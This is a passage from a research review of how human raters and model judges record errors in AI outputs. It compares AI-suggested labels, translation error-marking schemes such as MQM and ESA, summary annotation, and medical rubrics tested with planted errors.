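Raters could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing numbers. To catch the third, they had to understand which figures counted, and most did not, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The same gap in knowledge led to false alarms. Only 21% of raters accepted one correct suggestion, because seeing that it was correct required knowing about two ways of calculating emissions from electricity. Error categories with technical definitions may have the same problem, and placing the definition next to the suggestion may not solve it.

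Half of the raters had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. In their abstract, Beck and colleagues warn that the extra work reduced engagement and made people accept more wrong suggestions. It did, but it also made them reject fewer correct ones. The effect on accuracy depends on the balance between the two:

accuracy = 1 − w × u − (1 − w) × o

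where w is the share of suggestions that are wrong, u is the share of wrong suggestions that raters accept, and o is the share of correct suggestions that they reject. Here w was 4/7. Accuracy was 68% when raters had to enter a correction and 66% when they did not, and the difference disappeared when the researchers took account of raters' characteristics.

For AI oversight, the warning may be more important than the accuracy figure. If a model suggests 1,000 labels and 50 are wrong, a rater who accepts them all is 95% accurate but has found none of the errors. Teams that want to find failures therefore need to measure u separately. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion creates no extra work for the person rejecting it.

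A bonus for the most accurate tenth of raters made no meaningful difference, and it didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. However, in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) found that the first items raters saw affected their later scores. Those raters scored how positive a review was from 1 to 5, a judgment that earlier items can influence more easily than checking a number in a table.

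Attitudes mattered more. People who had expressed more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones, and they were more accurate overall. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people may explain the difference. If the pattern holds, an AI company's enthusiastic staff may miss more errors when reviewing its model's suggestions than outside sceptics would.

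Every rater in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results show which wrong suggestions people accept, but not whether they would have done better reading the tables unaided. The errors that only 31% of raters caught may have been hard to spot even without suggestions.

### Highlighted errors in translations

The experiment in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024) did include unaided raters, and its results are more favourable to suggestions. It adapted an existing scheme in which raters mark error spans and then score the translation from 0 to 100. In the new version, a tool based on GPT-4 first highlighted possible errors, and professional translators could delete, change or add highlights before giving their own score. The tool was designed to mark too much, on the assumption that people can remove a false highlight faster than they can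 find a missed error.

To check whether raters were paying attention, the researchers damaged some of the translations and did not highlight the damage. One planted error put squirrels into a sentence about a postponed meeting. Raters saw both the damaged and the original version, in random order.

| | Unaided | With suggested spans |
|---|---|---|
| Error spans marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
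| Planted errors marked | 56% | 71% |
| Damaged version scored lower than the original | 86% | 76% |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |

The tool alone marked 1.51 spans per segment, so most of the increase in the first row came from its suggestions. The second row is therefore more interesting. Raters with highlights marked more of the planted errors outside the highlights than unaided raters did, the opposite of what we would expect if highlights narrowed attention. However, different people did the two tasks, so one group may have been more thorough.

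Unaided raters marked the damage less often, but they were more likely to score the damaged version below the original. The two measures are not directly comparable, since someone scoring at random would put the damaged version lower about half the time. Still, the contrast suggests that some unaided raters noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking it. In terms of the four steps, the highlights may have made raters more likely to record the errors they noticed, rather than better at noticing them. Raters who are already editing highlights may find it natural to add another.

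Raters also trusted the tool less after a planted error. They accepted 84% of its highlights in documents just before one and 73% in documents just after. An occasional obvious mistake by the machine may help keep reviewers alert.

When the tool marked no errors in a segment, raters added none in 88% of cases. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool misses few errors, and propose leaving such segments out, which would save almost a quarter of the cost. But raters could also have added nothing because they assumed that unmarked segments had no errors. They left 29% of the planted errors unmarked, and most real translation errors are subtler than the planted ones. If the unmarked segments were left out, nobody would check them for errors the tool had missed.

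The GPT-4-based tool may also have favoured translations by GPT-4, which was one of the competing systems. Both the tool and the raters who used it ranked GPT-4 first. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and suggest combining highlights from two different models.

### Critiques in a model's own words

A model can give the rater a written critique instead of a label or highlight, and the critique can describe a fault that has no category in the error taxonomy. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. The critiques also helped with summaries that other people had written to mislead.

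In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested a model that critiques computer code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and for naturally occurring errors people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. But it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

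Invented flaws take more effort to reject than false highlights, because a rater may have to work through a plausible argument first. Raters would probably accept many of them if agreeing took one click and disagreeing required an explanation. Both experiments used much weaker models than those now available, so their rates of missed and invented flaws are a poor guide to current systems.

### When suggestions widen attention and when they narrow it

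A suggestion can increase the total number of faults on record while hiding some kinds of fault. If a machine marks a share s of the real faults, raters keep a correct mark with probability k, and they find an unmarked fault with probability n, the share of faults that reach the record is

s × k + (1 − s) × n

In a hypothetical example, unaided raters record 50% of all faults. A machine then marks 60% of the faults, and raters keep 95% of its correct marks but become less watchful elsewhere, recording only 20% of the unmarked faults. The new form looks like an improvement because the total recorded rises from 50% to 65%, but if the machine never marks omissions, raters record only 20% of them, down from 50%.

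For unexpected failures, therefore, n is the value that matters, and only two of the experiments measured anything like it. It seems to have fallen among mammogram readers, while among translators it rose or fell depending on the measure. Differences between the tasks could explain this. The translators had to read short texts and then give their own overall score, and the tool's many false highlights gave them constant reasons to doubt it. The mammogram readers were searching for something faint, and they could mistake an area the tool left unmarked for one it had judged clear.

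Suggestions are thus more likely to widen raters' attention if raters must read the whole output anyway, can check each suggestion quickly and can easily add their own findings. They are more likely to narrow it if faults are subtle, if checking takes specialist knowledge, or if raters treat unmarked passages as approved. Treating unmarked passages as approved is a particular concern with long chatbot replies, where skipping them saves the most time.

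Delaying the suggestions may help. In experiments with mammograms, people who searched each image before the computer's marks appeared missed fewer cancers than people who saw the marks from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. Letting people decide when to see the marks was less practical, because they asked to see them in only 34% of trials.

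## Different error-marking schemes applied to the same translations

Machine translation researchers have used several error-marking forms on the same translations and compared the errors recorded, which few other fields have done. Much of this work comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people rate translations by competing systems every year. The forms differ mainly in how much of an error taxonomy they include.

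### One sentence under three schemes

In the simplest scheme, raters give only an overall score from 0 to 100. In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), they instead highlight every error span, rate its severity (usually minor or major) and choose its type from a list. The core list has 36 subcategories and the full one about 200, according to *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026). *Error Span Annotation* (ESA) keeps the highlights and severities but drops the types, and raters finish by giving an overall score.

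MQM raters do not score the translation themselves. In its simplest form, the score follows from their marks:

MQM-like score = −5 × (number of major errors) − 1 × (number of minor errors)

Kocmi and colleagues give the example "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted". The German translation changed "collards" to "cabbages" and "chard" to "lard", and an ESA rater scored it 17. The severities and error types below are plausible additions, and the first row assumes that a rater without highlights would have given the same score.

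| Scheme | What the rater records | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | A number | 17 |
| MQM | "Cabbages": major, mistranslation; "lard": major, mistranslation | −10 |
| ESA | "Cabbages": major; "lard": major; then a number | 17 |

The ESA record shows where the errors are and how serious the rater thought they were, and the MQM record also labels both as mistranslations. Omission is the only error type that ESA records identify, because ESA has a tag for missing text.

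ESA also lets raters lower the score of a translation they dislike even if they can't point to a faulty word. In one item of the ESA tutorial, raters mark no words but set the score to around 70. Under the MQM formula, a translation with no marks gets a perfect score.

Another weakness of the formula is that it doubles the penalty for a text twice as long, even if errors are just as frequent. It can also count one mistake twice. In a translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension", the system chose the German verb for entering data, and the rater marked both the verb and the auxiliary that goes with it. The weights fit raters' judgments well, however. When Kocmi and colleagues looked for the weights that best matched ESA raters' own overall scores, a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one.

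### The same German translations, four counts

Kocmi and colleagues reused English-to-German translations from the 2023 WMT campaign. They took 207 source segments, most of them paragraphs, each with 12 machine translations and one human translation. Different people rated the translations in two ESA runs and one MQM run, and the researchers compared the results with those of the original MQM campaign.

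| Campaign | Raters | Error spans per segment | Share marked major |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA, first run | 8 bilingual speakers | 0.45 | 37% |
| ESA, second run | 10 translators | 1.00 | 32% |
| MQM, new run | 10 professionals with MQM experience | 0.53 | 33% |
| MQM, original campaign | A separate team | 3.37 | 33% |

The error count from the new MQM run falls between those from the ESA runs, which suggests that having to name an error's type does not greatly affect how many errors people record. The counts from the two MQM campaigns differ more than sixfold. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the raters, although the original raters also used different software and saw the documents in a different order.

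The taxonomy could still have a moderate effect that these figures don't show, because no rater used both schemes. The MQM raters had more relevant experience, and they might have marked more errors if they had not had to classify them. Classifying does take time, and the typical MQM rater spent 49 seconds on a segment, compared with 34 for the typical ESA rater. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that MQM raters saved time by skipping minor errors, since they were less consistent about which segments contained any. But minor errors made up 67% of the marks in the new MQM run, about the same share as with ESA, which counts against this explanation.

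By contrast, MQM raters marked more of the passages that the researchers had damaged on purpose (76%, compared with 56% for ESA raters). Either MQM's error list or the raters' experience may have made them more thorough. However, ESA scores were lower for the damaged version than for the original 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM scores.

Raters did not choose error types consistently. When the MQM raters repeated the task two months later, only 29% of their errors overlapped with an earlier mark, and 19% also had the same main category. A chart of error types based on one rater's single pass would therefore look rather different if the same rater repeated the work.

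### Better raters find several times as many errors

Popov and colleagues compared raters more directly, using English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 campaign. In-house raters, who were native Russian speakers with advanced English but did not need a translation degree, repeated the ESA task. A second team of 13 professional translators used the researchers' own scheme, RATE, which has ten error types, an "other" category and five severity levels.

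| | Original campaign | In-house raters | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | ESA, no types | ESA, no types | RATE, short list of types |
| Errors per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

The first two columns use the same scheme, yet the count is five times higher in the second. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of raters may matter even more than the choice of scheme. But the in-house team also had extra examples of major and minor errors, took about four times as long and saw eight translations of each passage together, so the difference may not come from the raters alone. The people, the time, the severity scale and the list all differ between the second and third columns, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having error types.

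A developer who switched annotation contractors between evaluating two equally good models could see the same increase, from 0.65 to 3.34 errors per output, and wrongly conclude that the second model was much worse.

### Rankings can agree when the records do not

Thirteen versions form 78 pairs. ESA and the new MQM run each put 74 of these pairs in the same order as the original MQM campaign, although both recorded far fewer errors than that campaign did. Plain overall scores from the 2023 campaign agreed less well with the original MQM order.

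A ranking of systems can stay the same even when raters leave many errors unrecorded, as long as they leave out about the same share of each system's errors. Hurried raters may therefore be enough for a team that only wants to know which of two models is better. Agreement on individual segments, however, was weak. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the two ESA runs scored 0.23 and 0.25 against the original MQM scores, plain overall scores 0.21 and the new MQM run 0.19. A stable ranking is therefore not evidence that the ratings reliably show what goes wrong in particular outputs.

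More thorough raters can also separate systems that less thorough raters cannot. In the Russian data, the overall scores from the original campaign divided eight sets of translations into two statistically distinct groups. The in-house raters' scores produced six groups, and the professional translators' scores produced seven.

### What a single number favours

The original MQM campaign ranked the human translation clearly first, while plain overall scores put it in the second group. Kocmi and colleagues think the raters who gave overall scores put more weight on fluency and style, which accounted for 60% of the errors that MQM raters found in the human translation. This is plausible because a reader notices a clumsy phrase at once but has to compare the translation with the source to find a wrong meaning. A rater who has just highlighted the errors relies less on that first impression.

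Popov and colleagues argue that ESA and MQM lean too far towards accuracy. The ESA instructions describe the score largely in terms of how much meaning survives, and most major MQM errors concern meaning. The professional translators in their study recorded almost twice as many errors of form as of meaning (3.00 and 1.56 per segment), but rated the errors of meaning as more severe (3.89 against 2.74 out of 5). When the translators scored fluency and accuracy separately, the human translation ranked first for fluency and third for accuracy, behind two machine systems.

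The two complaints can both be true, because overall ratings depend more on what is easy to notice, while scores that weight major errors heavily depend more on what the instructions define as major. A developer could not tell from either number that a chatbot's replies had become more accurate but harder to read, unless someone scored accuracy and readability separately.

### Whether raters without a list find a wider range of errors

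Kocmi and colleagues say another advantage of ESA is that raters can highlight a wider range of errors because they have no predefined list. The counts don't measure this range, since raters could mark twice as many errors that were all mistranslations.

Popov and colleagues point out that the core MQM list, though long, has no category for tautologies, a common fault in Russian and French, but has two overlapping categories for dates. It also places unjustified euphemisms under mistranslation instead of style. An MQM rater who finds a tautology must choose a category that doesn't fit or leave the error out, while an ESA rater can just highlight it.

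The overlap between marks is the closest thing to a test, since a high overlap would suggest that raters without a list of error types found little that raters with one had missed. In the German data, the marks from the original MQM team, which used a list, covered 93% of those from an ESA run, which did not. That figure must be too high, because the calculation counts two marks as matching if they share a single character and treats a segment with no ESA marks as fully covered. ESA raters averaged at most one mark per segment, so many segments probably had none.

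In the Russian data, the professional translators, who had a list, marked 65% of the errors that the in-house raters marked without one. The list may have discouraged the professionals from recording the other 35%, but those could also be false alarms or matters of taste. The in-house raters marked only 52% of the errors that the professionals marked.

Popov and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to have the same people use every scheme. A proper test would randomly assign raters from one pool to a form that lists error types or one that doesn't, then have other people classify all the marked errors. If the list narrows what raters look for, the group without it should find more tautologies and other unlisted errors, even if both groups mark the same number of errors overall.

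Kocmi and colleagues point out that ESA marks can be classified later. The advantage is that raters don't have to name the errors they find, and the taxonomy can be based on those errors.

### What the annual campaign uses now

WMT adopted ESA in 2024. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the 2025 campaign used it for all but two of the 16 language pairs with human ratings, English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, which still used MQM. ESA is attractive mainly because it costs less. It is faster and doesn't require people trained in the MQM categories, who are expensive and, for some languages, impossible to find.

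The raters in 2025 ranged from professional translators to linguistics students and paid crowdworkers, depending on the language. Raters for English to Ukrainian spent 23 seconds and marked 1.1 errors per segment, while those for English to Icelandic spent 62 seconds and marked 4.9. Some of this gap must reflect the quality of the translations, but the figures can't show how much. The organisers also stopped planting errors to check raters, a method they considered costly and unreliable. Instead, they gave all raters for a language one identical task, which can't reveal an error that everyone misses.

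Literary texts received the highest scores in 2025, which surprised the organisers. One of their explanations is that raters using an error-marking form may give high scores to a translation that contains no mistakes but loses the author's voice. Such a translation can fail without any single word being wrong, as can a chatbot's reply that is correct but useless to the person who asked.

In 2026 the campaign moved to a *contrastive* version of ESA, in which raters see several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on English to Japanese translations. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the average time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and raters' scores differed less from one another. The number of errors marked per segment also fell, from 1.9 to 1.5, although the researchers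 had expected that finding a mistake in one translation would help raters find mistakes in the others. Raters may have become more selective or missed more errors. The study judged quality by how well raters agreed and how stable the rankings were, neither of which would reveal missed errors.

The new form also lets raters return to earlier screens, which helps when they recognise a new kind of error halfway through and want to check for cases they passed over. There is a comment box for unexpected problems, but it is behind an icon in the corner of the screen. It will probably collect few comments, because people seldom volunteer answers that a form does not visibly offer.

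*In the Blind* (2026) describes the resulting data, which contains 561,481 error spans that raters marked in the output of 48 systems. The error-type field is empty for every span. Raters called 49.1% of the errors major, compared with about a third in the German experiment, but the languages, systems and instructions have all changed since then.

The missing error types matter more than they would have a few years ago, because WMT (2026) now gives systems extra instructions, such as to use a glossary or a formal tone, and counts a failure to follow them as a translation error. The marks alone can't show how many of the half million errors are such failures. WMT also uses these human ratings as the reference when it tests automatic evaluation methods.

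### Models that use the same list

Language models and people can mark different errors even when they use the same taxonomy. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in 225 translated test questions in nine languages, and gave four models the same MQM-style list of error types. The best model, GPT-5.2, reached an F1 score of 0.55 against the linguists' error spans, and the others scored between 0.13 and 0.23. Some of the disagreement was about where an error begins and ends, but raters also differed on what counts as an error. For example, when the English original was odd, both people and models sometimes marked this as a translation error.

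The study used only one linguist per language, so it can't show how well two professionals would have agreed. Models have also improved quickly since then. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes a model-based evaluator that detects error spans as well as human experts do, at about a twentieth of the cost. But the paper measures this against experts' marks, so we can learn little from it about errors the experts overlooked.

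### Marking errors in summaries

Evaluations of summaries usually check whether the source supports each statement. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied short hotel highlights that a language model had written from longer descriptions. After inspecting some examples, they settled on three error types. Information is *non-checkable* if the description doesn't contain it, *misleading* if the highlight takes it out of context, and *incorrect* if the description contradicts it. None of these covers a highlight that leaves out something important.

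In one study, 124 paid crowdworkers marked error spans in 496 highlights. They found no errors in 58% of the highlights, non-checkable information in 20%, misleading information in 19% and incorrect information in 7%. They used "non-checkable", the label closest to "I can't tell", in slightly more highlights than either of the other two labels.

The raters probably marked too many spans as errors. Only 24% of them passed both attention checks, and when company experts reviewed 60 of the marked spans, 32 contained no error. Overmarking was worse with long descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that raters marked information as an error when they could not find it quickly, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. The form had no option for "I didn't find this", so a rater's failed search could be recorded as a model error.

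Among the models that did the same task, Gemma 3 produced the mix of error types closest to the human one, but it used "non-checkable" too rarely. GPT-4o marked far too many errors, especially as "incorrect", and o3-mini marked very few. A company that relied on Gemma 3 alone would have undercounted a type of error that the experts ranked as the second most harmful to the business, after incorrect information. All three models are now old, and the human labels used for comparison were poor, so this is weak evidence that raters in general neglect such a label.

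Agreement between raters was also lower when their labels had to match. Two groups of crowdworkers marked errors in the same highlights. For hotels with long descriptions, their error spans matched with an F1 score of 0.34, which fell to 0.20 when the labels also had to match. For shorter descriptions, the score fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Even with only three error types to choose from, raters often labeled the same passage differently, and more often they didn't mark the same passage at all.

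## Tests of rubrics against errors they do not list

Raters who mark error spans start from the output and look for faults, while raters who use a rubric start from its criteria and decide whether the output meets each one.

OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something desirable and as little as −10 if it describes something harmful. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is

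score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

### Why an unlisted error costs nothing

In an invented example, an adult with a headache asks a chatbot what to take. One answer recommends 1 g of paracetamol, a normal dose. A second answer is identical except that it recommends 10 g, which can seriously damage the liver.

| Criterion (invented) | Points | Answer with 1 g | Answer with 10 g |
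|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a common painkiller | +5 | Met | Met |
| Explains when to see a doctor | +7 | Met | Met |
| Asks about other medicines | +4 | Not met | Not met |
| Recommends antibiotics | −6 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 12/16 = 75% | 12/16 = 75% |

If the rubric also gave 8 points for a safe dose, the first answer would score 20/24 (83%) and the second 12/24 (50%). Without that criterion, the model judge may well detect the overdose but has nowhere to record it, like the radiologists who saw a breast mass but could only mark lung nodules.

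Four yes/no criteria allow only 16 patterns of marks, and answers with the same pattern get the same score however much they differ in other ways. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, describe a more general proof by Gupta and colleagues that, for any fixed list of criteria, some possible measure of quality has no correlation with the rubric's scores. The proof doesn't show how often real rubrics miss real errors.

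### Thirteen kinds of planted error

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting errors in medical answers. OpenAI's model o3 answered 500 HealthBench questions. Two other models decided which of 13 error types could plausibly occur in each answer, and a third inserted one error at a time without seeing the rubric. Automatic checks left 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers. GPT-4.1 then scored both answers in each pair using the physicians' criteria.

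The altered answer scored lower than the original in 31.1% of cases, the same in 57.7% and higher in 11.2%. Some of the lower scores were probably due to chance, since grading the same answers again changed the outcome for 13% of pairs. If random variation lowers scores as often as it raises them, the rubrics penalised only about 20% of the errors.

In the table, an error counts as missed if the score did not fall. The third column shows how often the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content, according to a panel of three models.

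| Planted error | Missed | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage: advises waiting when the patient needs care | 27% | 24% |
| Treatment that contradicts medical evidence | 40% | 45% |
| Treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 43% | 47% |
| Over-triage: urges emergency care without need | 53% | 47% |
| Omission of a critical step or safeguard | 66% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 69% | 41% |
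| Overgeneralisation from limited evidence | 80% | 64% |
| Wrong dose or schedule | 80% | 72% |
| Unsupported additional diagnosis | 81% | 80% |
| Fabricated study, statistic or guideline | 81% | 95% |
| Unjustified confidence | 82% | 79% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 84% | 88% |

The 13th type, failing to ask for necessary information, occurred in only six pairs.

Physicians can foresee that a question about chest pain needs a criterion about emergency care, but they are much less likely to write a criterion for every number an answer might contain. The errors they failed to anticipate could be serious. Twelve clinicians and medical students reviewed a sample of the altered answers, and every review of a wrong dose or threshold concluded that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Only half of the reviews of fabricated evidence reached that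 conclusion.

Rubrics often missed errors even when they included a relevant criterion, although Farrow and colleagues regard missing criteria as the main limitation. About two thirds of the omissions had a relevant criterion, but the score fell for only a third. Across all error types, the judge's marks on relevant criteria favoured the original answer only about 22 percentage points more often than the altered one. One likely reason is that a criterion can mention the right drug without specifying the dose.

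Longer rubrics did not solve the problem either. They produced fewer ties, but the extra differences favoured the altered answer about as often as the original. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' own questions with only about two criteria per question, did even worse, with 89% of pairs tied.

A better judge model helps somewhat. On a similar set of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the score for 40% of altered answers and GLM 5.2 for 41%, compared with 31% for GPT-4.1. However, GLM 5.2 gave the altered answer a higher score in 17% of cases.

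Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors are less representative than the ones models make on their own. Each inserted error was a small change to an otherwise unaltered answer. A model that misunderstands a question may make several connected mistakes, which would probably affect more criteria. The overall result also depends on the mix of errors. The most common type was fabricated evidence, which was also one of the types rubrics missed most often.

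### Adding criteria and checking facts

If the problem is a missing criterion, one remedy is to add it. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 error descriptions into a criterion worth −7 points and applied all of them to the original and altered answers.

| Planted error | Altered answers that triggered the matching criterion | Original answers that did |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 90.6% | 1.1% |
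| Over-triage | 86.4% | 0% |
| Treatment error | 61.8% | 0% |
| Additional diagnosis | 59.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe for this patient | 56.8% | 0% |
| Under-triage | 43.6% | 0% |
| Wrong dose | 30.8% | 1.4% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 27.1% | 0% |
| Wrong threshold | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| Unjustified confidence | 15.1% | 1.4% |
| Omission | 2.2% | 0% |
| Overgeneralisation | 1.4% | 0.5% |

The criterion about failing to ask for information was unusable because the judge applied it to about 45% of the original answers. The other criteria had false alarm rates below 2%, but that figure is misleading for the criterion about fabricated evidence. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the judge still labeled 29 of them fabricated, often on the grounds that their dates were in the future. It also labeled eight of ten real studies from before 2024 as fabricated.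 Its training data apparently included few recent studies, and it apparently treated most citations of this kind as fabricated. The original answers probably contained too few such citations to reveal the problem.

The judge also confused error types. Among answers with a treatment error, 72.5% triggered at least one criterion meant for a different error. This may not matter for an overall score, but it would distort a count of which errors are most common.

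A rubric can also use a catch-all criterion such as "contains no factual errors", which works rather like an "other" category. Farrow and colleagues tested 12 general criteria, several of them about accuracy, on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers from another dataset. GPT-4.1 scored the correct answer higher in 71% of pairs, but the smaller model Qwen3-14B in only 47%. With about 29 detailed criteria per question, the figures rose to 79% and 75%. A catch-all therefore relies on the judge's own knowledge, while specific criteria supply some of what the judge lacks. They supplied an unusual amount in this experiment because the model that wrote them had access to the research summary behind each correct answer.

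Judges can also check answers against outside sources. In a trial with 380 HealthBench pairs of original and altered answers that the rubric had scored equally, GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims and searched the web for evidence. It extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found 87.5% of those claims unsupported, so it caught about 78% of the errors. But it also called the original text unsupported in 55.3% of cases. Nobody checked whether those originals were correct, so an unknown share of these apparent false alarms may be real errors. The trial excluded omissions, such as a missing warning, because they leave no claim to check.

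### What rubrics do well

A rubric makes judgments easier to compare because everyone answers the same questions about each output. In the HealthBench experiment, pairs of model judges agreed on 88–91% of marks for question-specific criteria, but on only 71–82% for criteria shared between questions. Rubrics also caught many of the errors that their authors were most likely to foresee, including nearly three quarters of the under-triage cases.

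Question-specific criteria can also improve a judge's choice between two answers. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) found that several models more often preferred physicians' answers to poor ones with physicians' question-specific criteria than with general criteria or none. The poor answers were fairly easy to reject, though, because a model had written them to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions.

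The planted-error study did not compare rubrics with a single overall score on the HealthBench pairs, so it doesn't show that judges would have caught more errors without a rubric. Poor detection is also not unique to HealthBench rubrics. Farrow and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Doddapaneni and colleagues (2024) in which model judges missed the drop in quality from planted flaws more than half the time.

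Still, some evidence suggests that criteria can narrow a model's attention. Chen and colleagues describe research in which rubrics made judges more accurate on ordinary examples but less accurate on examples designed to mislead them. They also cite a test on legal tasks in which rankings based on rubric scores correlated weakly with the correct quality ranking (0.15), while rankings based on pairwise comparisons correlated strongly (0.91). Legal writing may be hard to split into separate yes/no criteria.

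### Rubrics written by language models

Experts' time is expensive, so developers often have a language model write the rubric. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared model-written rubrics with expert-written ones for 1,147 pairs of replies about everyday questions, coding, science, safety and other subjects. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse reply was longer or better formatted. The experts wrote their rubrics from the user's request alone, before seeing either reply.

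Five methods for generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. The most successful one started from broad criteria that people had written. Depending on the method, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched none of the experts' criteria. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which seems too harsh. The experts deliberately listed only essential requirements, usually four to six per request, so an unmatched criterion could still be sensible.

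But the missing criteria clearly mattered. The table shows how often model judges picked the reply that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and some judges did worse because many of the pairs were chosen to mislead them. The gap between generated and human rubrics was widest for safety questions, where judges were right in 25–39% of cases with generated rubrics and at least 88% with human rubrics.

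In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the reply to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so it favours a reply that invents a rate of 3% over one that correctly asks for it.

Generating more rubrics did not improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly selected criteria from each human rubric. Showing the model human-written rubrics for similar questions is more promising, and Dhole obtained better rubrics this way.

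A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. Chen and colleagues report that in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling for Open-Ended Tasks* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with naively generated ones. Judges in that test choose between two responses, one of them objectively better. In RubricBench, however, every judge in the table did better with its own rubric than without one. The harm therefore depends on the rubrics and the task. Newer models have since overtaken most of those used in both studies.

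A judge could also learn to reject bad rubrics. The judge in *C2* (2026) assesses whether a rubric is useful before applying it, but the paper includes cases in which the judge followed a misleading rubric or rejected a helpful one.

### Criteria without a rule for conflicts

A rubric without weights can list every relevant quality and still not determine which of two outputs is better. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to get to campus. Reply A names two ways to travel and mentions the cost. Reply B recommends one way and uses no more than 12 words. Each reply meets two of the four criteria. If A's criteria are weighted 0.35 each and B's 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin.

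Model judges often choose a winner even when told not to. Pan and colleagues gave six models the correct result for every criterion, told them to declare no winner when the criteria conflicted, and banned majority voting. The models still picked a winner in 9–81% of 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. All 577 choices that stayed the same when the replies swapped places favoured the reply that met more criteria, as majority voting would.

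These models were not using step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers turned reasoning on for three models in a similar test, they found only two violations in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't make up for a missing rule. When GPT-6.1-sol read pairs of replies with known conflicts and no instructions for resolving them, it named a winner in 176 of 400 judgments, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption behind its choice. When it was given an explicit rule, it named no winner in any judgment.

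As in other forced choices between two replies, recording only the winner can hide a serious failure, even one that the rubric lists. Keeping the mark for each criterion would preserve a record of the listed failure.

### Criteria that change as people read

The experiments above used language models to apply the rubrics. The best-known evidence about people comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), in which Shankar and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners evaluate a language model's outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Some wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*.

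A rubric fixed in advance cannot include criteria that its writers would learn only by reading the outputs. However, a study of nine people with no comparison group can show that people change their criteria as they read outputs, but not how many failures a fixed rubric misses as a result. People may also change their criteria for bad reasons, such as getting used to a common fault.

RubricBench provides a later, indirect test. Its experts wrote their criteria before seeing the replies, although the researchers also checked some rubrics against other model replies. Judges using the experts' criteria agreed with human preferences in up to 85% of pairs, so much of what people care about can be anticipated from the request. But judges can choose the better of two replies with a rubric that doesn't cover every fault in them. A direct test would randomly assign people to write criteria before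 or after reading a sample of outputs, then count how many failures in new outputs each set of criteria covers. Another way to find what a rubric lacks is to have reviewers who have never seen it look for faults.

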